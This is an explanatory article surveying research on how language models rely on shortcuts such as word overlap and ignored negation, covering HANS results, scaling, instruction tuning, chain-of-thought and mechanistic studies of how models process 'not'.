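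Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem that a misleading association will outweigh the correct one if it is frequent enough in the training text. But to prove it, they assume that the rest of the prompt doesn't change how plausible the two options are relative to each other, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding fact. They also didn't measure how often the associations occur in training text.

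Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less reasoning was wrong on 17.4% of those questions and 34.2% of the rest. A simple preference for famous names, like the popularity cue in the river comparisons, would produce the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a prize or university. Models may also have more information about famous people, which would make them easier to rule out.

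In a second test, the prompt contained all the information the model needed. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which normally makes sense for such a short distance, but the car has to be there. On 500 questions about everyday situations, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek, without reasoning, 36.4%. Some of the official answers are debatable. One question is how to pass a message to a projection operator during a live show, and the official answer treats walking over to tell the operator as a mistake.

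## What changed with larger models, instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning

The copies of BERT that failed on HANS had about 110 million parameters, the adjustable weights of a network. Some later models have thousands of times as many. Developers also began to train models to follow requests, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. These changes came close together, so comparing BERT with a current model can't show which of them weakened the shortcuts. Several studies better separate their effects by varying one or two of them at a time.

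### Larger networks and longer fine-tuning

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the overlap items in HANS. They used a base version of each network and a large version about three times the size, and tested both after one epoch (a single pass through the training data) and after six. They trained each version six times and reported the median, because copies of the same network can generalize so differently.

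| Model | Epochs | MNLI | HANS, hypothesis follows | HANS, hypothesis doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
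| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy on the items where the shortcut fails rose from 3.6% to 92.4%. Accuracy on MNLI rose by only 5.5 points, so a developer choosing between these models by MNLI score would hardly have noticed the improvement on those items.

The models in those two rows differ in size, length of training and pretraining, since RoBERTa learned from more text than BERT. In the rows between them, RoBERTa-large got 81.4% of these items right after one epoch, while RoBERTa-base got 9.7%. Five more epochs raised RoBERTa-base's score to 76.8%. So for RoBERTa, either a larger network or longer training was enough to remove most of the problem.

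BERT-base, by contrast, improved little overall. Its average over the last two columns rose from 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 53%, while RoBERTa-base's rose from 55% to 87%. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut as the gap between those columns. BERT-base's gap fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, but much of that drop came from new mistakes on items where the hypothesis does follow. The model answered "entailment" less often without becoming much more accurate. Longer fine-tuning seems to help only if the network has learned something better than the shortcut in pretraining. It can also strengthen a shortcut that the training data rewards, as it did with word frequency.

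The improvement didn't extend to every task. The researchers also trained networks to detect paraphrases using pairs of questions from Quora, then tested them on misleading pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" RoBERTa-large got only 23.9% of these right after six epochs. The best network, ELECTRA-large, got 42.0%, although it scored 92.5% on ordinary pairs. So a network that had nearly stopped matching words when trained for inference still matched them when trained to detect paraphrases. In a third task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, the large version of ELECTRA beat the base version by about 18 points on misleading items, while training beyond the first epoch added only about one point.

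### Learning from rare counterexamples

Training on MNLI does very little to discourage the overlap rule, since only about one pair in 3,000 is a useful counterexample. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn better from such rare cases. Early in fine-tuning, a network can reduce its errors fastest by learning whatever works for most pairs. Once it gets those pairs right, the exceptions make up more of the remaining error, and further epochs give the network more chances to learn from them. This would explain why the networks picked up the shortcut early and dropped it later.

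The researchers suspected that large networks already had their advantage before fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences that the networks hadn't seen and ranked them by the probability that a group of language models assigned them. They then compared the base and large networks' perplexity, which measures how poorly a network predicts words. The large networks were better mainly on the improbable sentences. The large version of BERT had 4% lower perplexity than the base version on probable sentences and 15% lower on improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%.

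This fits the account but doesn't prove it, because it shows only that two abilities occur together in two pairs of networks. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger networks can memorize more, which helps them learn from many kinds of rare case. But memorizing 128 exceptions wouldn't help with new sentences about doctors and lawyers. To do well on HANS, a network has to treat the exceptions as examples of something general, such as the difference between subject and object. Pretraining probably supplied that distinction and fine-tuning determined whether the network used it, as with the swapped sentences that Min and colleagues added.

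### HANS with 530 billion parameters

Prompting a model doesn't train it on MNLI's counterexamples. The developers of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, tested it on HANS with a few solved examples in the prompt, taken from constructions other than the one being tested. GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, never did significantly better than guessing, however many examples the prompt included.

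Megatron-Turing scored 70.2% with two examples. The examples helped partly by showing the model what an answer should look like. Without them, it assigned an average of only 70% of the probability to the two permitted answers, compared with 100% when it had two examples. The model also answered "non-entailment" more often when more of the examples were non-entailments. The developers raised the score to 78.6% by adding examples and shifting the threshold between the two answers to offset such preferences.

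They also reported accuracy for each of the 30 constructions, using 32 examples and a similar correction. The table shows the average accuracy over the five constructions in each group.

| Shortcut | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 64% | 98% |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% |

A model that only matched words would score near 100% in the first column and near 0% in the second. Megatron-Turing instead rejected too many valid inferences on overlap items. For example, it accepted 46% of inferences such as the one from "The secretary and the lawyers called the president" to "The secretary called the president". But it accepted 64% of the valid inferences in this group and only 2% of the invalid ones, so it could tell them apart. Moving a threshold can't create that ability, because it only trades one kind of error for the other.

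Megatron-Turing also did well on passive sentences, on which BERT had failed even after retraining. It rejected 95% of the wrong inferences and accepted 75% of the right ones. BERT may have lacked a good representation of the passive, but this larger model with more pretraining evidently had one.

Hypotheses that repeated a run of words from the premise still misled the model. It did worst on garden-path pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where it was right only 26% of the time. Overall, the model seems to have had a fairly general grasp of grammar alongside the word-overlap shortcut, but that grasp was weaker when the hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise.

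### Why accuracy on negated questions can fall and then rise

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) added negations to ordinary two-option questions. One question asks what pushing on a pedal is an example of, and the right answer is "force" rather than "speed". The negated version asks what it isn't an example of, so the right answer becomes "speed". They tested four model families, each in several sizes. When the prompt contained only the question and its options, accuracy fell as the models got larger in three families. In the fourth, a series of GPT-3 models with further training on human preferences, accuracy fell and then rose.

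Zhang and colleagues explain this by dividing the task into two skills and measuring each. The models' accuracy on the plain questions rose steadily with size, but their ability to tell a negated question from the plain one stayed low until a certain size, then rose sharply. Below that size, a model gives the same answer to both versions, so as its accuracy on the plain questions improves, it gets more of the negated ones wrong.

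A formula can illustrate this. Let a be a model's accuracy on plain questions and n the chance that it registers the negation. If it registers the negation, it is right whenever it would have been right about the plain question. If it misses the negation, it answers the plain question and is right only when it would have got that question wrong. Then:

accuracy = na + (1 − n)(1 − a)

The numbers below are invented.

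| Chance of registering the negation | Accuracy when a = 0.6 | Accuracy when a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 40% | 10% |
| n = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| n = 1 | 60% | 90% |

Knowing more lowers the score when n is below 0.5 and raises it when n is above 0.5. If the models in a family gain knowledge first and register negation later, their scores will follow a U shape as model size increases. The formula assumes that the two skills are independent and that registering a negation always reverses the model's choice, assumptions that may not hold for real models.

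A falling score therefore doesn't show that larger models understand less. In the illustration, both models ignore every negation, and the one that scores 10% is better than the one that scores 40% at answering the questions without the negation. A score far below chance is more informative than one near chance, because a model can be wrong that consistently only if it is answering some other question correctly.

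The study was designed to make the trend easy to see. It drew its 100 test questions from a set of 944 for which accuracy on the plain versions clearly rose with model size. Some of the questions are also odd, such as one asking what a child does not want, for which the official answer is "marriage" rather than "love". A model could also tell the negated questions from the plain ones by noticing the word "not", without understanding how it changes the sentence's meaning.

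### Whether larger models use shortcuts more

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight prompted models on their Shortcut Suite, which contains ordinary MNLI items, items from HANS, and ordinary items with distracting changes. One change adds an irrelevant truth, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis. The addition contains a negation but doesn't change the correct label, because it is always true.

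When answering directly, GPT-4 got 85.6% of the ordinary items right and 100% of the overlap items where the shortcut fails. With the irrelevant negations, its accuracy fell to 54.3% and it answered "contradiction" more often, as a model that relied on "not" as a cue would. GPT-4 was therefore still vulnerable to the negation shortcut, even though it avoided the overlap one.

Negation probably doesn't explain all of that fall. GPT-4 scored 67.4% when the researchers added "red is red" or a similar phrase five times, although these phrases don't contain "not". The additions also make the questions strange, so a careful reader might hesitate to say that a sentence about the Old Testament entails anything about colors, even though every premise entails a statement that can't be false.

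Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless they reason first. They base this on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models and report the same pattern in Llama 3. The table shows the Llama 2 results on HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The first three rows are for prompts without solved examples, and the last three are for prompts with three examples picked at random from MNLI.

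| Items and prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, no examples | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Subsequence, no examples | 46.4% | 6.0% | 53.8% |
| Constituent, no examples | 25.4% | 0.8% | 34.9% |
| Overlap, three examples | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| Subsequence, three examples | 59.5% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Constituent, three examples | 33.1% | 12.1% | 1.6% |

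The claim that accuracy falls with model size doesn't hold when the prompt contains no examples. The largest model did best on two of the three groups and about as well as the others on the third. The middle model did far worse on two groups than the next smaller and next larger models, which is hard to explain by size. With three examples, accuracy did fall with size on all three groups, and the largest model answered "entailment" to almost every HANS item, whether or not the hypothesis followed.

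Small models can also rely on shortcuts. When given examples, ChatGLM3-6B, which has only 6 billion parameters, accepted every HANS hypothesis, right or wrong. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on all three groups of misleading items, with and without examples. Model families differ in many ways besides size, but these comparisons don't support a general rule that stronger models use shortcuts more.

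Bandel and colleagues found that larger networks rely less on overlap, which seems to conflict with the Llama result with examples. But RoBERTa was fine-tuned on all of MNLI, including its rare counterexamples, while Llama's prompt contained only three random pairs. Only about one such prompt in a thousand would include a counterexample, so Llama would rarely have had one to learn from, whatever its size.

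Solved examples can also make models' answers less reliable. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from them, and Megatron-Turing's answers did follow the mix of labels in its examples. If larger models respond more to the prompt, three unrepresentative example pairs could distort their answers more. That would explain the Llama figures, but the study didn't vary the examples systematically enough to test it. Greater size also doesn't weaken the effect of some cues. When nouns were deleted, the larger of two OLMo 3 models kept about as much of its above-chance accuracy as the smaller one.

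### What instruction tuning changed

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with its instruction-tuned variant InstructGPT on several tests of negation. The first three tests below add "not" to sentences from existing inference datasets. The fourth, NaN-NLI, has sentences in which the negation covers only part of the meaning, such as "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had". The last column shows results when the prompt mentioned that the question required reasoning about negation.

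| Test | Guessing | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI with "not" | 33% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| MNLI with "not" | 33% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| RTE with "not" | 50% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| NaN-NLI | 33% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| MoNLI | 50% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

InstructGPT did much better on the first four tests, and the reminder helped it further. Increasing size alone had helped little. Models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters mostly scored at or below chance on these tests, and GPT-3 did no better than the smallest of them on most of the benchmarks.

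The exception, MoNLI, tests whether a model correctly handles negation, which reverses some inferences. If a man owns a dog, he owns a mammal. But if he doesn't own a dog, he may still own a cat, so it doesn't follow that he owns no mammal. Truong and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT had learned the first inference and applied it to negated sentences too. An explanation that ChatGPT wrote for a similar item contained this mistake. If they are right, InstructGPT went wrong by using what it had learned about how dogs and mammals are related without accounting for the negation. The test has only 200 items, so the difference between 47% and 40% may not mean much.

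Instruction tuning also didn't help when the models had to complete a sentence. Given "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", a model should avoid words like "painkiller". Such wrong words made up 17.2% of the weight of GPT-3's top predictions and slightly more, 19.5%, for InstructGPT. The gains therefore appeared when the model answered questions about negation, but not when it continued negated statements.

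The cause of these results is uncertain. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its instruction-tuning data, and Truong and colleagues point out that it may have included similar exercises. If so, InstructGPT might have learned the exercises instead of learning to apply what it already knew. The two models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003, were also separate releases and may have differed in other ways.

Truong and colleagues find further support in FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. They write that it beats GPT-3 on most of the inference tests, but in their results it does so on only two of the five. It scored 47.7% on the SNLI items and 77.0% on the RTE items, well above GPT-3, but was level with GPT-3 on MNLI and behind on the other two. Instruction tuning can make up for a large difference in size on some tests, but the evidence for a general ability to handle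 negation is weak.

*Can Large Language Models Truly Follow your Instructions?* reports that larger models did worse on negated instructions, on average across nine benchmarks. This was true of InstructGPT and even of models fine-tuned on negated instructions. The formula for negated questions would predict this decline for any model that registers the negation less than half the time. Truong and colleagues expected their own findings to become outdated quickly, because ChatGPT did well in a small trial on difficult items from their tests.

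### What step-by-step reasoning changed

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It requires no change to the model's weights, so researchers can test the same model with and without it and isolate its effect more easily than that of instruction tuning.

In the study of negated questions, Zhang and colleagues found that all four model families improved with size when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. GPT-3's accuracy, which had fallen with size, now rose steadily. Further training on human preferences had a smaller effect, with accuracy still falling at first as size increased, then rising. However, the chain-of-thought prompts also contained solved examples, which the plain prompts didn't, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing how to answer a negated question.

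Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking models to reason without giving them examples. They conclude that reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but on constituent items it merely made Llama 2 13B less inclined to answer "entailment", as longer training did for BERT-base. The model's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on the misleading items but fell from 95.9% to 53.9% on those where the hypothesis does follow. The average of the two stayed at 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

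The same is largely true of the eight models together. The table shows their average accuracy on HANS when they answered directly and when they reasoned first.

| Shortcut | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 77% → 75% | 68% → 74% |
| Subsequence | 77% → 72% | 48% → 51% |
| Constituent | 76% → 73% | 40% → 47% |

The models improved on items where the shortcut fails but got worse on items where it works, and average accuracy across both kinds changed by between −1.0 and +2.4 points. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average score on items with irrelevant negations by about 6 points, but it also raised the score on ordinary MNLI items by 5, so the gap barely narrowed.

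Some models did improve. Mistral-7B went from 49.4% to 69.6% on ordinary items, and its average on overlap items rose by more than ten points. GPT-4 went from 80% to 94% on misleading constituent items with almost no loss on the others, but it fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on misleading subsequence items.

A model can use a chain of thought to work out a sentence's grammar, but it can also write the shortcut into that reasoning. Google's Gemini-Pro had to judge whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended them. It wrote that the hypothesis restates the premise, that the two sentences have the same syntax, and that the hypothesis therefore follows. None of these steps identified who did the recommending.

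Yuan and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the reasoning, using another NLI model to check for contradictions between its steps. Only 35% of GPT-4's explanations for ordinary items passed, although 81% of its answers were right. The test was probably too strict, because an explanation failed if any two of its steps had more than a one-in-three probability of contradicting each other. The judging model may also use some of the shortcuts the study was looking for.

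Reasoning has had clearer effects in newer models. In most of those tested, it reduced both errors about pairs of scientists and the effect of option order. In the tests with deleted nouns, only the one model that reasoned before answering had nearly the same results on MNLI and ANLI. Developers now train many models to reason at length, whereas most of the models in Shortcut Suite were only prompted to think step by step. This training may matter more than the written steps, but these studies don't separate the two effects.

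### The newest models on easy questions

By late 2026, the best models rarely fail on short, simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions most people can answer, some in text and some with pictures. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

The researchers were more interested in whether models are right every time, so they arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and required a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and across the group. By this standard, the top five models averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra. All five solved every group at least some of the time. Among all 18 models, the gap between what a model could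 do at best and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Requiring several right answers in a row would produce much of the drop for the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who needs a model to work unattended. But it doesn't by itself show that changing the wording exposed a shortcut, since occasional random errors would produce a similar result.

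How the researchers chose the questions also affects the scores. They included an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore contains more difficult cases than a random set of easy questions would, and a model's error rate in ordinary use could be lower.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture don't have steam rising from them. A model that processes the negation correctly will still fail if it can't detect which mugs are steaming.

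Two other benchmarks from November 2026 show similar weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench*, which tests basic visual abilities, counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and all the models failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. *TuringSpace* set models interactive visual puzzles and attributed 57.1% of their failures to perception, most often to misjudged depth. In one puzzle, a model rotated a crooked photograph, checked it, judged it level and submitted it still three degrees off. More reasoning is unlikely to correct an error like this if the model misreads the picture each time it checks.

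These visual failures are weak evidence about whether models still use shortcuts in inference. Humanity's First Exam also has more relevant text questions, which require a model to suppress its usual response, for example by following a negative instruction, or to manipulate symbols by a rule while ignoring their meaning. A familiar pattern can still interfere with following the instruction on such questions.

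## How models process the word "not"

Negation is the best-studied case in which the same model has both a concept and a shortcut. A model that understands "not" should be able to apply it to any phrase. After "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it should rule out frogs but still name an animal. The shortcut is to ignore "not" and continue with a word associated with "amphibian", such as "frog". A different fault is to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, which gives the word too much weight.

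The first results suggested that models had only the shortcut. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added negations to fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts. The large version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". For most models and kinds of fact, the rank correlation between the answers to the two versions was above 0.85. Among the exceptions, BERT's first choice was "Toyota" for "Lexus is owned by" but "Ferrari" for "Lexus is not owned by".

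They also trained BERT from scratch on an artificial set of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It recalled about 90% of the sentences it had seen but completed only 20% of new ones correctly. After fine-tuning to label sentences true or false, it labeled every new one correctly. Predicting words hadn't been enough to teach the network negation, but it could learn negation when training required it, at least in a small data set with ten pairs of opposites.

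### Suppression and construction

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) compares two ways a model could handle the amphibian sentence. In the first, suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In the second, construction, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation, which then raises the scores of other animals, such as mammals.

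To process "not", a model has to do more than add up associations. Adding them is enough to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", because "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely. But "not" doesn't make any particular answer more likely by itself, so it has an effect only in combination with the phrase it negates.

Earlier studies of language models mostly found suppression. Zhou and colleagues cite brain research in support of construction, but in the title of one of those studies, Zuanazzi and colleagues (2024) describe negation as mitigating rather than inverting how the brain represents adjectives, which sounds more like weakening an idea than creating its opposite.

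### Models that react to "not" and still get it wrong

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, making 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains "not" and the other has "indeed" in its place. Each prompt has a suitable answer, such as "dog" for the animal that is not an amphibian and "frog" for the one that is. They tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters each, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. A model gets a negated prompt right if it scores the suitable answer above the other prompt's answer, such as "dog" above "frog", so guessing would be right half the time.

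They also measured sensitivity, which is the share of pairs in which "not" moves the scores in the right direction. For each prompt P, let

Δ(P) = score of "dog" − score of "frog"

A pair counts as sensitive if Δ is higher for the prompt with "not" than for the one with "indeed", even if "frog" still ranks first. The last column of the table shows accuracy after the researchers disabled part of the network.

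| Model | Accuracy with "indeed" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not" after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models nearly always reacted to "not", but their answers were right only about half the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have a working mechanism for negation but that something else overrides it.

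Sensitivity alone is weak support for this, because it counts any shift in the right direction, however small. If "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points after "indeed" and by 5.9 after "not", the pair counts as sensitive. Some of the shift could come from "indeed", which may strengthen "frog". The researchers checked that randomly chosen pairs of answer words didn't shift as much on average, so the effect is real. But a model would also get a high score if it associated "frog" only a little less strongly with "not an amphibian" than with "indeed an amphibian".

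### Disabling the late attention layers

The ablation provides better evidence. Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers for each token. Within a layer, attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the numbers at the last token, so information about "not" has to reach that token.

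Zhou and colleagues disabled attention by letting each token take information only from itself and a meaningless marker at the start of the text. This is a fairly mild intervention, because heads already direct 64–80% of their attention to those two places. The researchers disabled attention in every layer from a chosen layer to the last, and tried different starting layers.

In Llama 3.1, disabling attention from layer 17 of 32 onward raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. All six models improved, by 8 to 21 points, and the best layer at which to start disabling attention was always in the second half of the network. By that layer, accuracy on the prompts with "indeed" was already close to its final level. The late attention layers had been promoting "frog" whether or not the prompt contained "not".

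The coexistence hypothesis predicts this improvement, while the replacement hypothesis does not. The researchers chose each starting point by its accuracy on the same prompts, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts, but this selection effect is unlikely to account for a 17-point gain.

Still, no model reached 70%. The shortcut may also operate in earlier layers or in the MLPs, which the ablation did not disable, or the ablation may have removed something useful. The negation mechanism may also often be too weak to produce the right answer, even without the shortcut.

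The researchers also disabled attention in one narrow band of layers at a time. In Llama, accuracy fell sharply when the band was around layer 14 and rose when it was around layer 17. Disabling much later bands made little difference. So the attention that negation depends on and the attention that works against it are at least partly in different layers.

The shortcut must come from pretraining, because these models have had no other training. OLMo 2's developers released copies of the model from different stages of pretraining, and Zhou and colleagues tested several. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then rose and leveled off. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut formed as accuracy fell, which would mean that a final accuracy near 50% doesn't reflect guessing. But accuracy could also have fallen because OLMo 2 learned which animals are amphibians before it learned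 to use "not", a simpler explanation that has been proposed for larger models that do worse on negated questions.

### From "not" to a constructed opposite

Zhou and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 and Mistral arrive at a right answer:

1. **"Not" reaches the phrase it negates.** By layer 4, a simple classifier that reads the numbers at "amphibian" can tell almost perfectly whether the prompt contained "not".
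2. **The middle layers carry the result to the last token.** The researchers replaced the output of some attention layers with their output for the prompt with "indeed". Around the middle of the network, this often switched the model's preference back to the wrong answer.
3. **What arrives favors an alternative.** The researchers translated the attention output directly into words, a method called the logit lens. For "not gas" it favored "solid", for "not in Asia" it favored "America", and for "not located near the ocean" it favored "inland".
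4. **Later MLPs turn the alternative into specific answers.** When Llama had to list operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

To compare construction with suppression, Zhou and colleagues used another language model to examine the words that the middle layers most strongly promoted and demoted. In more than 80% of examples, the promoted words included some related to the opposite of the negated phrase, such as "solid". In more than 30%, the demoted words included some related to the negated phrase itself. The researchers conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

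The 80% figure is generous because an example qualified if any of the top ten words in any of nine layers seemed related, and the instructions gave "Remaining" as acceptable evidence for "not biodegradable". The study has no comparable count for prompts without "not", so it's unclear how many of these words would have appeared anyway. The evidence for the fourth step is also thin: the researchers examined about 20 examples by hand, and in eight of them found components that clearly promoted an alternative.

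### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in newer models but explained them differently. They took questions about facts, fictional worlds and pictures from six existing tests and negated each with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". This produced about 105,000 pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one.

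The models repeated themselves in 37% to 71% of these cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the rate fell from 61% for the smallest to 37% for the largest. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

On average, the open models were more likely to repeat the answer they should have avoided when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues consider this significant because knowing the capital of Spain should make it easier to avoid naming it. Each model also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and it was much more likely to repeat the answer it should have avoided if that was one of them.

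They looked for the cause mainly in a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, using questions on which it had successfully changed its answer. The effect of "not" first reached words like "the capital of" and went from there to the last token, where it set off three changes:

- **The model retrieves the original answer less strongly.** Some attention heads normally look back at "Spain" and bring up "Madrid". With "not" in the question, they pay less attention to "Spain".
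- **It keeps the right kind of answer in view.** Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- **It promotes a favorite.** Certain MLP neurons raise the scores of particular answers of that kind, such as "Paris".

To confirm that these parts matter, the researchers set five heads and 256 neurons back to their values for the question without "not". Gemma then gave the original answer 56% of the time.

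The neurons tended to favor the same few answers whatever the original answer was, which is the main way the mechanism falls short of a concept of negation. A person who usually says "Paris" when asked for a city that isn't a given country's capital will pick another city when the country is France. The model doesn't reliably adjust in this way, so the mechanism works only when the answer it favors isn't the one ruled out.

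Yoon and colleagues used these findings to design a training method. They compare the model's scores for each possible next word with and without "not", then exaggerate the difference:

target = plain + β · (negated − plain)

Suppose a model gives "Madrid" 10 points and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, and adding "not" changes these scores to 8 and 7. "Madrid" still wins. The method increases β until another answer leads by 4 points, the original lead of "Madrid". Here β is about 2.7, which makes the targets about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". The method then trains the model to match these targets.

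After training on one of the six sets of questions, Gemma changed its answer 97% of the time on new questions from that set, up from 58%, and 85% of the time on the other five, up from 47%. Its general abilities hardly changed. The targets only enlarge the model's own reaction to "not", so that reaction must usually have been in the right direction already.

Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of alternative answers worked equally well by this measure, but it taught Gemma a new shortcut. On the training set, Gemma gave its most common answer for each kind of question 92% of the time, up from 9%. When that answer was the one to avoid, Gemma was more likely to repeat it than before fine-tuning.

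### The comparison with people

Yoon and colleagues contrast these mechanisms with human negation. They cite an account in which people first think of the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. The models instead weaken the original answer and strengthen a favored one.

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) describes some of the evidence about people, which comes from brain recordings. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the brain produces a response called the N400, which reflects how unexpected the word is. In a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, this response suggested that people expected "bird" after "A robin is a" and also after "A robin is not a", even though it makes the second sentence false. Like BERT's response, this early response reflects the association between the words and is unaffected by "not". People given time to think still know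 that a robin is a bird, so the association and the concept evidently coexist in them too.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that, according to later work, people may not always process the original meaning before the negation, because context and the available alternatives can shape the meaning as it forms. The early experiment also used odd sentences. A 2008 study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg included more natural ones, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is not very easy", where there is some reason to use "not".

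A more basic problem with the comparison is that the brain recordings show how people understand statements, whereas the models had to come up with an alternative answer. Yoon and colleagues didn't ask people to answer their questions, so they have no human results to compare with the models' repetition rates.

### Whether the question is fair

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question because it has countless right answers and it's hard to see why anyone would want one. A person might reasonably take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid", or ask what the question means. Ettinger judged "A robin is not a" too open-ended for accuracy to be a useful measure. Kassner and Schütze considered it appropriate that models completed "The capital of X is not" with words such as "listed" or "known", since people rarely write sentences that say which city isn't the capital.

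Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to check whether each question was grammatical and clear and whether it negated the whole of the original. Luna rejected 17% of the questions, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 240. However, Luna was instructed not to reject a question for being unusual in conversation, so the checks establish what the questions literally mean but not how people would answer them.

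"Madrid" is wrong if the question is taken literally, and a model that treated every "not" as a slip would be unreliable. Comparing the four forms of negation could help test whether models treat "not" as a slip, because nobody writes "What is by no means the capital of India?" by accident. The repetition rates show that "not" often fails to change a model's answer, but measuring how far this is from human behavior would require people to answer the same questions.

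This objection applies less to Zhou and colleagues' prompts. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a frog" is false on any reading, and the test only measures whether the model prefers "dog" to "frog".

### Where the two explanations differ

Both studies find that models weaken the negated idea and promote an alternative, and that "not" acts through the words it modifies before it affects the last token. Both also find that the model responds to "not" even when its answer is wrong. For example, one attention head in Gemma cut its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when the model repeated its answer.

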